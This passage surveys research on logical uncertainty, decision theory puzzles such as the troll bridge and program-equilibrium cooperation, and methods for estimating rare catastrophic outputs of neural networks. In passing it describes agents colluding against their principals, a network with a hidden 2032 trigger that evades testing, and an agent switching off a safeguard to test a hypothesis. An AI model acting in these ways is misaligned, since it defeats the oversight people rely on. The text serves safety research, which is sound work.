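By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The proof contains no error. S is true, but only because finding the proof led the agent to leave the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

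A different agent might look for any proofs about what its actions pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. This works here because the proofs that each bill pays its face value are very short. But if someone replaces the universe with a long, convoluted program that behaves identically, the proofs of face value have to work through all that code, while the spurious proof hardly gets longer, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

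A more reliable fix is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. PA can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA also proved S, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore, if PA is sound, it can't prove S.

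### Two copies of one program

The prisoner's dilemma adds a second player. In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose one player thinks the second will cooperate with probability q, whatever the first player does. Then cooperating is worth 2q on average to the first player, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for any q, so game theory recommends it in a game played once.

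If both players are copies of the same deterministic program with the same input, the calculation is wrong, because they can't act differently. Let c be the probability the program gives to the claim "this program outputs cooperate". Both copies cooperate with probability c and both defect with probability 1 − c, so

expected payoff given cooperation = 2c / c = 2,

expected payoff given defection = (1 − c) / (1 − c) = 1.

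The program should therefore cooperate. But it can make this comparison only if c is strictly between 0 and 1. One of the two outputs is logically impossible, so a logically omniscient program would set c to 0 or 1, and one of the fractions would become 0/0.

Soares used this example to answer an Open Philanthropy reviewer who thought that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. He argued that reasoning about what a deterministic program would do requires a way to assign probabilities to both outputs, so a theory of logical uncertainty has to come first.

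Players that are exact copies of each other are the easy case. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops the usual assumption that the other players' policies stay the same when one player changes its own, and explicitly represents how the policies may depend on each other. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma then counts as an equilibrium. However, the players must already agree on a method for evaluating counterfactuals, which the five-and-ten agent lacks.

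### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program. But as Critch notes, adding a single comment to one copy's code makes them both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced FairBot, whose choice depends on its opponent's behaviour instead. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true things about programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

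Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Let F be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves F, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves "if F is provable, then F is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves F. The argument has the same form as the one that cost the five-and-ten agent $5, but here the self-fulfilling sentence describes a good outcome. It also works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

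The original FairBot may search forever, so no real computer could run it. Critch's version considers only proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. For this version, he proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose the proof system can show, for all k at once, that a claim about k is true whenever it has a proof within the limit. Then the system proves the claim for every k above some threshold.

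The proof fits within the limit because one argument of fixed length covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes 20 binary digits for a million and 333 for 10¹⁰⁰. The limit therefore grows far faster than the proof the FairBots need to find. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

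Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem and says that a good explicit bound would turn the argument from a "possibility theorem into a budget". It also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might use the same methods to collude against the people they work for.

### True claims without short proofs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this theory in the proof checker Lean. It calls the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

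In their proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot can't cooperate, because it would first have to prove that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false if their actions are opposite. So for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With Critch's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

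Both programs fail to find a proof, although the claims they were trying to prove are true. CupodBot cooperates only because its own search fails, and proving that the search fails takes more than k characters. A program that acts only on proofs therefore treats the true claim that CupodBot cooperates the same way it treats a false claim or one it has barely examined.

*Math for AI safety* suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence instead of proof, such as the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates". Suppose an agent cooperates whenever this probability is at least 0.95, and the probabilities are well calibrated. It can then cooperate with programs about which it can prove nothing, and in borderline cases it averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, against 1 for mutual defection. But it loses FairBot's guarantee against being exploited, since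 about one in twenty of these borderline opponents will defect. The probability also doesn't show whether the opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected, so the agent has to compare its own actions separately.

### Prices for actions not taken

A natural way to make this comparison is with a logical inductor's conditional prices. Each day the agent faces a new five-and-ten problem, calculates its expected payoff given each action, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this approach fails, and they credit Garrabrant with pointing out why.

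Suppose one trader starts with nearly all the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is accurate, and its bet about the $10 is called off because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses no money, so it can make the same bets every day. No other trader can profit from correcting the mistake, so the market can satisfy the logical induction criterion while the agent keeps taking the $5 forever.

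An agent that almost never builds successors faces the same difficulty, because conditional prices are reliable only if the condition keeps a reasonable probability. If the condition A has a price of 0.10, an error of 0.001 in the price of "A and B" changes the price of "B given A" by one percentage point. If A has a price of 0.001, the same error can change the price of "B given A" from 0% to 100%. The errors shrink over time, but so does the price of an action the agent never takes.

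The standard patch is exploration, which means the agent takes any action it becomes too sure it won't take. Every action then happens occasionally, so the trader's bets about the $10 sometimes count, and the trader loses its money. The agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores. But an agent that explores 1% of the time makes about 10,000 deliberate mistakes in a million decisions, and some mistakes can't be undone.

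An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because exploration shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who won't steal. The interviewer may be unable to predict a theft that comes from rare random exploration, so the agent may learn that stealing is profitable. But if the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

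Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it, but can't predict when the agent will explore. While both are cooperating, a random defection earns the agent 3 instead of 2, so it learns to defect. The opponent then predicts defection, and both end up with 1. Randomly cooperating now earns the agent 0 instead of 1, so exploration gives it no reason to return to cooperating.

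Small doubts about hardware don't solve the problem either. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It associates going right with being broken, which would have many other bad consequences, so it always goes left. It has a well-defined probability for going right, but it still hasn't worked out what is on the right path.

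### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem, due to Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule and exploration themselves cause trouble. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, it does this if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

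Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be formalized in PA. Suppose PA proves X and the agent crosses. Given its code, the agent must also have proved that it gets 0 or 10 for crossing. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent does not cross.

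Staying put is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. A commenter on the post also thought the reasoning was sound, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply compared this to chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before judging it insane. Otherwise, the player might avoid a good move that looks insane only because the player always avoids it.

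The agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend in the version with probabilities. The agent maximises its expected payoff and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Almost the same proof works, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, an agent that was 50% sure of its own logic should expect about 5 points from crossing, but this agent still stays put and gets 0.

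Learning from experience doesn't prevent the failure either, according to the post. If the troll also punishes exploration, an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. The post omits the proof of this result. *passing troll bridge* reports that the standard form of logical induction appears to allow this failure, and that the same loophole might bring back the spurious reasoning of the five-and-ten problem.

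An agent can escape the problem by following logic less strictly, so that it doesn't immediately become certain of what it proves. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski instead seeks a solution in which the agent does become certain of whatever it proves. He also mentions an easier solution, evaluating actions with a separate notion of counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities, but someone would still have to say what those counterfactuals are. *Troll Bridge* concedes that the problem may be too hard and that trolls of this kind are not a high-priority concern. The problem is useful as a test for theories of counterfactuals, and it shows that removing the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, while keeping it leaves the agent stuck at the bridge.

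### Promises and rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid counterpossibles by never asking what an untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives an actual reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

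- Its estimates are not too high on average, in the limit.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total rewards in these tests must fall further and further below the total promised.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, let the $5 be worth 0.5 and the $10 be worth 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. The agent receives 1 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn an average of 1 in the limit, which requires taking the $10 almost every time. The rich trader's trick doesn't work here, because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends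 and can't make another option look worse.

The paper builds such an agent using auctions. In each round the hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, but none can bid more money than it has. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so that it can eventually bid again. In the paper's example, hypothesis 3 gets 1/9 in the first round and 1/900 in the hundredth. The sum of its allowances grows without limit, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, which is far less than the known algorithm for logical induction needs.

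Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always find an option with a reward of at least some known amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that much in the limit. The same holds for options whose rewards look random to a reasoner with the agent's computing power. For example, the agent might repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, choosing them has an expected reward of 0.5, and it learns to take the 0.6.

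The theory also handles a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot make consistently. One option gives a certain reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient deterministic agent would know in advance which option it chooses and would then prefer the one it doesn't choose, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so it settles on the certain 0.5.

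In games, two of these agents can learn to play almost any combination of strategies that gives each more than it could secure on its own. In Critch's prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the agents may settle on cooperation and get 2 each. Each cares only about the current round, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later punishment. But the theorem doesn't predict cooperation, because it equally allows agents that defect nearly all the time and average 1.01.

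Like logical inductors, these agents have guarantees only in the limit. They must also keep testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards than the agents expect to get. If such a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for switching off a safeguard, the agent has to switch it off repeatedly to test the prediction. It is an open question whether the theory can be extended so that the agent's beliefs also respect logical relations, as a logical inductor's do.

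### Should the problem be repeated?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who works with learning theory, prefers to define what a good agent should achieve over a series of problems and then prove that some algorithm achieves it. She objects to starting from single puzzles about what an agent proves about itself. The usual measure of performance is regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best strategy in some class. If an algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, its average regret per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, a bound like this shows how long the learning will take.

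Kosoy thinks questions about what an agent should do may be poor starting points, or may not even make sense, unless the agent has a series of problems to learn from. To study games between programs that can read each other's code, she would repeatedly pair up learning agents from a population and show each one its opponent's code, so that they could learn from experience how to reason about code. She thinks models in which agents try to prove theorems about each other are poorly motivated. *Troll Bridge* gives her position some support, since an ordinary reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can cross the bridge if it starts out expecting a good result.

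Self-reference causes problems for regret too. An agent that always takes the certain 0.5 in the offer above earns 500 over 1,000 rounds, the most it could have earned. But in every round the other option would have paid 1, so its regret is 500 and keeps growing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent can keep its regret low by choosing at random, but they reject low regret as a requirement of rationality, because minimising regret can mean minimising the reward the agent actually gets. Kosoy accepts that the measure of regret needs refining.

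Demski agrees with much of the objection. He also wants to treat a decision problem as part of a series, since a learning agent may do badly on any single problem and can only be expected to do well eventually. But he doesn't want the designer to supply the right series. He argues that once an agent has understood the rules of chess, its progress should depend on how long it thinks, not on how many real games it has played. It can practise on computations, such as imagined games, many times before its first real game. To do this, it must work out for itself which computations resemble its situation, and Demski wants a measure of regret that captures this skill.

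Kosoy replies that an agent needs a training series even to learn the rules of chess. She agrees that learning by thinking is valuable, but doubts that it requires formal logic. Her alternative, which she calls half-baked, is to connect a reinforcement learner to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. In its spare time, the learner could discover that a faster program gives the same answers as a slow one that predicts its surroundings well. It could then use the faster program when it has to act, without having proved anything about either.

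## Estimating a neural network's behaviour without sampling it

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. Before releasing a network, they may want to know how often it will do something catastrophic on a given range of inputs. The weights already determine the answer, so the developers' uncertainty is logical. They usually reduce it by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If the true rate is one in a trillion, a billion test runs will almost certainly find none, and the developers won't be able to tell that rate from one in a trillion trillion.

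In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains why such small rates matter. After release, a network receives inputs unlike those in its tests, and behaviour that was very rare can become common. His example is a network that behaves well unless its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates on old news articles, but a capable network might notice the inconsistencies and keep behaving well. They could instead define a probability distribution over articles in which the president's name and other details vary. If 20 details each have a one in ten chance of looking right, one article in 10²⁰ triggers the bad behaviour. Sampling would practically never find such an article. A method that estimated the probability from the network's internals might still reveal the danger, and the developers could then train the network to avoid it.

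The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a network's structure could help in estimating how often it fails. Suppose a second program reads the network's outputs and reports a catastrophe when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds in one case in a million. The catastrophe rate is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three rates separately takes only about 3 million.

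This shortcut is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cause, such as evidence that it is 2032, makes all three hold together, the true rate could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study this kind of multiplication when nobody can prove that it is valid. They start from a rule that the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated. If someone has estimates for P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related, the default estimate is

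P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The estimate is provisional, and anyone who notices a connection between A and B should revise it.

Number theorists often reason this way. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one x in 190. This estimate of how common twin primes are suggests that there are infinitely many, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. But the two events are connected. If x is an odd prime, for example, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly one in 145.

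The same rule also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities don't include the risk of having overlooked something. An estimated catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't include that risk either.

Another of their examples uses SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits. The question is whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. Nobody could check all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. If each output bit behaves like an independent fair coin, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one input does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Changing this estimate substantially would take a major discovery about how SHA-256 works.

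Christiano and colleagues want to turn this informal practice into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, the estimator always returns an answer and revises it as it receives more arguments.

It is surprisingly hard to say what a good estimator should do. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must sum to 1, but this estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. A good estimator should give each 1/4. The paper therefore requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. It also requires the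 estimator to accept proofs, to ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and to presume independence when no argument suggests a connection. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements.

They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because no estimator could meet that requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose which arguments to present could mislead even an ideal estimator.

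For a small circuit with three input bits, treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives a 30/64 chance, about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 2/8, or 25%. The estimate is wrong because it ignores that two of the gates share an input and so tend to agree. The paper describes an estimator that can use advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

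*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of quantity were usually too low, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors, the earlier approach, have a similar property in the limit, but they would give weight to an argument like the one about twin primes only after many such arguments had led to accurate predictions.

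### Judging guesses by their average error

Another way to define the best affordable guess is by its score. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begin with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is not prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22%. Taking the bet is worthwhile at anything above 1/11, or about 9%. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

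To make "about 22%" precise, Kosoy and Appel consider a whole family of questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average of (P − truth)² ≤ average of (Q − truth)² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. If the answers look like fair coin tosses to every fast program, for example, always answering 1/2 is optimal.

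Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators approximately follow many of the rules of probability, even though the definition doesn't include those rules. Under suitable conditions, the estimators are calibrated, and their estimate that one of two incompatible events occurs is approximately the sum of their estimates for each. If two questions are independent, meaning that the answer to one gives a fast program no useful information about the other, the product of their estimates is an optimal estimate that both answers are yes. This makes the presumption of independence a theorem, but only for cases that meet a formal condition. Any two optimal estimators for the same family give nearly the same answers on average.

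Such an estimator is not guaranteed to exist. If someone supplies a short hint for each size k, one exists for every family of questions, under a somewhat looser standard of error. But the hint is the best short program for that size, and there may be no way to compute it. Kosoy and Appel prove that an estimator exists without hints when a fast program can generate random questions from the family, together with answers that are correct on average. Their algorithm tries every short program on such examples and uses the one with the lowest error.

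The catastrophe rate of a randomly chosen network meets this condition. One run on a random input gives 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the average result is the rate. But average squared error is a poor measure when the rates are tiny. If they shrink faster than any power of k, a program that always answers "zero" counts as optimal. The algorithm also relies on a program because it scored well on examples, regardless of why it did. The Alignment Research Center wants estimates that follow from the network's structure, because a network can behave well on every example and still contain a rare trigger.

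### From one neuron to a whole layer

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the total Z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One could estimate the neuron's average output by drawing 100 values of Z. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.584/10, or about 0.058. Calculus gives the exact answer with no draws at all:

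average of max(0, Z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Sampling would need about 34 million draws to bring the standard error down to 0.0001.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to whole networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In their experiments, all layers have the same number of neurons, n, called the width. The weights are random, but the method receives one particular network's weights and estimates that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

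In the first hidden layer, each neuron's total is a weighted sum of normal variables. This sum is exactly normal, so the one-neuron calculation gives the exact average output. The second layer is harder because its inputs have passed through ReLU and are no longer normal, and because neurons that share inputs are correlated.

The method, called cumulant propagation, therefore carries a summary of each layer's distribution forward to the next. The summary consists of cumulants, which come in orders. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. Second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how far two neurons rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method works in four steps:

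1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Pass the cumulants through a layer's weights. If m is the list of averages, S the table of covariances and W the table of weights, the totals have averages Wm and covariances WSWᵀ. Similar formulas cover the higher orders. This step introduces no new error.
3. Pass the cumulants through ReLU, using formulas for normal variables with corrections from the higher cumulants. This step is approximate.
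4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the average at the output.

For example, suppose two neurons have standard normal totals with a covariance of 0.1. The simplest formula in step 3 multiplies the covariance by each neuron's chance of having a positive total, which gives 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025. The exact covariance of the outputs is 0.0258. The formula is the first term of a series in powers of the covariance, so it is accurate when the covariance is small. In a wide random network with n neurons per layer, covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 when n is 256.

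The formula works badly for a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself). For an input variance of 1, it gives an output variance of 0.25, but the exact value is 0.341, and this error does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

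The method tracks cumulants only up to a fixed order K, plus a few extra terms, and applies the presumption of independence by treating the rest as zero. With K = 2 it treats each layer's totals as jointly normal, and with K = 3 it also tracks three-way relations. In a wide random network the neglected terms are small, because each total is the sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions.

### Results on random networks

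For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n², so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the method isn't necessarily 256 times faster at width 256. It also assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend the result.

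Much of the gain comes from storing the cumulants efficiently. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³ entries, or about 17 million. The table is regular enough to be stored in a form whose size grows with the square of the width instead of its cube, and the method can keep it in this form from layer to layer.

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion samples through the networks to get the correct answers, then compared the methods' errors for the same number of arithmetic operations. At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation as the best versions of cumulant propagation to reach the same mean squared error. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, cumulant propagation at K = 4, the highest order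 tried, did worse than sampling. A standard refinement of sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The losses at eight layers probably occur because each approximate step feeds its error into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 4, going from two layers to eight would multiply the error by 4⁴ = 256. Sampling error does not grow with depth. A wider network should restore the advantage over sampling, but nobody knows whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or on a narrow network when the required error gets very small.

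Counting arithmetic operations also makes the current software look faster than it is. In running time, cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than expected from the operation counts, because a small, inefficiently programmed share of the operations took most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve the estimates for random MLPs.

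### Rare events

The experiment more relevant to safety uses a network whose final step outputs 1 if a total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. On a network of width 256, Wu and colleagues gave cumulant propagation, with K = 3, about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

Sampling fails badly in this range. If the true probability is one in a million, most batches of 5,695 samples contain no event, so the estimate is zero. About one batch in 176 contains an event, and the estimate is then 1/5,695, which is 176 times too high. The root mean squared error is about 13 times the true probability, whereas always guessing zero would give an error equal to the true probability. By this measure, guessing zero is better than sampling whenever the true probability is below about 1 in 5,695.

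Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to around 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

A normal approximation would not have been enough, because tails are sensitive to small departures from a bell curve. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million cases. A skewness of only 0.05, too slight to notice in a graph, roughly doubles that rate. Third-order cumulants capture this lopsidedness. Wu and colleagues also tried measuring these cumulants by sampling and applying the same formula at the threshold, but this was less accurate than calculating the cumulants from the weights.

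Such an estimate can also be used to train the network. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, samples some inputs, measures the loss (a measure of how badly the network did), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 10 million inputs and carries a loss of 100 million. It then adds 10 to the average loss, which may be more than everything else combined. A training run that samples a million inputs has about a 90% chance of never including the event, in which case it does nothing to prevent it. A run that estimates the average loss from the weights could make the event less likely without producing an example of it.

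Wu and colleagues therefore expect these methods to reduce catastrophic failures and to make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. More efficient training would improve AI capabilities, which bears on whether to publish the methods.

The training results so far are modest. Wu and colleagues trained a small "student" network of width 8 to copy a random "teacher" of width 16, and compared their method with ordinary training using similar compute per step. With their method, the student learned slightly less efficiently. They suggest this is because the method's guarantees cover random networks, and a network stops being random once training begins. The kind of error may also matter, because sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel out, whereas cumulant propagation makes systematic errors that can push every step in the same wrong direction.

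### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center believes that these results are an instance of something much more general, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It says that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation of the network's structure, about as long as the list of weights or shorter. Given the weights and this explanation, the estimator meets three conditions for every number of samples N:

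- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N random inputs.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of the average of N samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

An explanation could satisfy this version by stating the average output. The full version gives the network a second input, called the context, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. On average across contexts, the estimator must do as well as sampling. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, one for each context, which is far too many to list in a short explanation.

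"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example conveys the idea. Suppose an estimator has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It then tries 100 of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked, giving 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no argument that connects those inputs to the others.

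The estimator deliberately does not generalise from examples, because any method that assumed untested inputs were like tested ones would misjudge a network that behaves well in tests and badly in 2032. If the output is in fact always 1, the estimator's answer is badly wrong. According to the principle, a short explanation of why the output is always 1 must then exist, and the estimator would get the answer right if given that explanation.

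Deduction should always be able to keep up with sampling if every difference that sampling can detect has a cause that an explanation can identify. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 50% of cases, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the outputs are like independent coin tosses, a gap this large across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs is too unlikely to be a coincidence, so something about the circuit must cause it. Some gates may share inputs, which an explanation can identify. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check the combinations one by one.

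The second possibility also explains why the principle is limited to matching sampling. If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, deduction can do only slightly better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure, but this does not follow from the principle.

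If the principle is true, it applies to much more than catastrophe rates. One could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. Any architecture can be written as a program, so a single estimator that worked for all programs with a time limit would work for every network. It would be a general method for one large class of logical uncertainties, the average outputs of known programs, and would need no more computation than sampling.

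The evidence so far comes from random objects. Besides random MLPs, the Alignment Research Center reports methods that match sampling for random logical formulas, for a standard quantity computed from random tables of +1s and −1s, and for the region where many random half-spaces overlap. Training has not put structure into these objects, so the estimator needs no explanation of learned structure. These cases test how well deduction handles randomness, but provide little evidence about whether short explanations exist for trained networks.

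### Why trained networks remain unsolved

Training can create dependence that cumulant propagation ignores. If 19 coins are tossed fairly and a 20th is placed so that the number of heads is even, any 19 of the 20 are independent, and the dependence appears only in joint cumulants that include all 20. For a layer of width 256, a full table of order-20 cumulants would have 256²⁰ entries. Such patterns are unlikely to matter in a random network, but training might produce one if doing so lowered the loss. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for networks with a single hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

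Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, but they leave the details to future work. The explanation would describe the structured part. Knowing that a short explanation exists doesn't help if finding it takes longer than testing every input.

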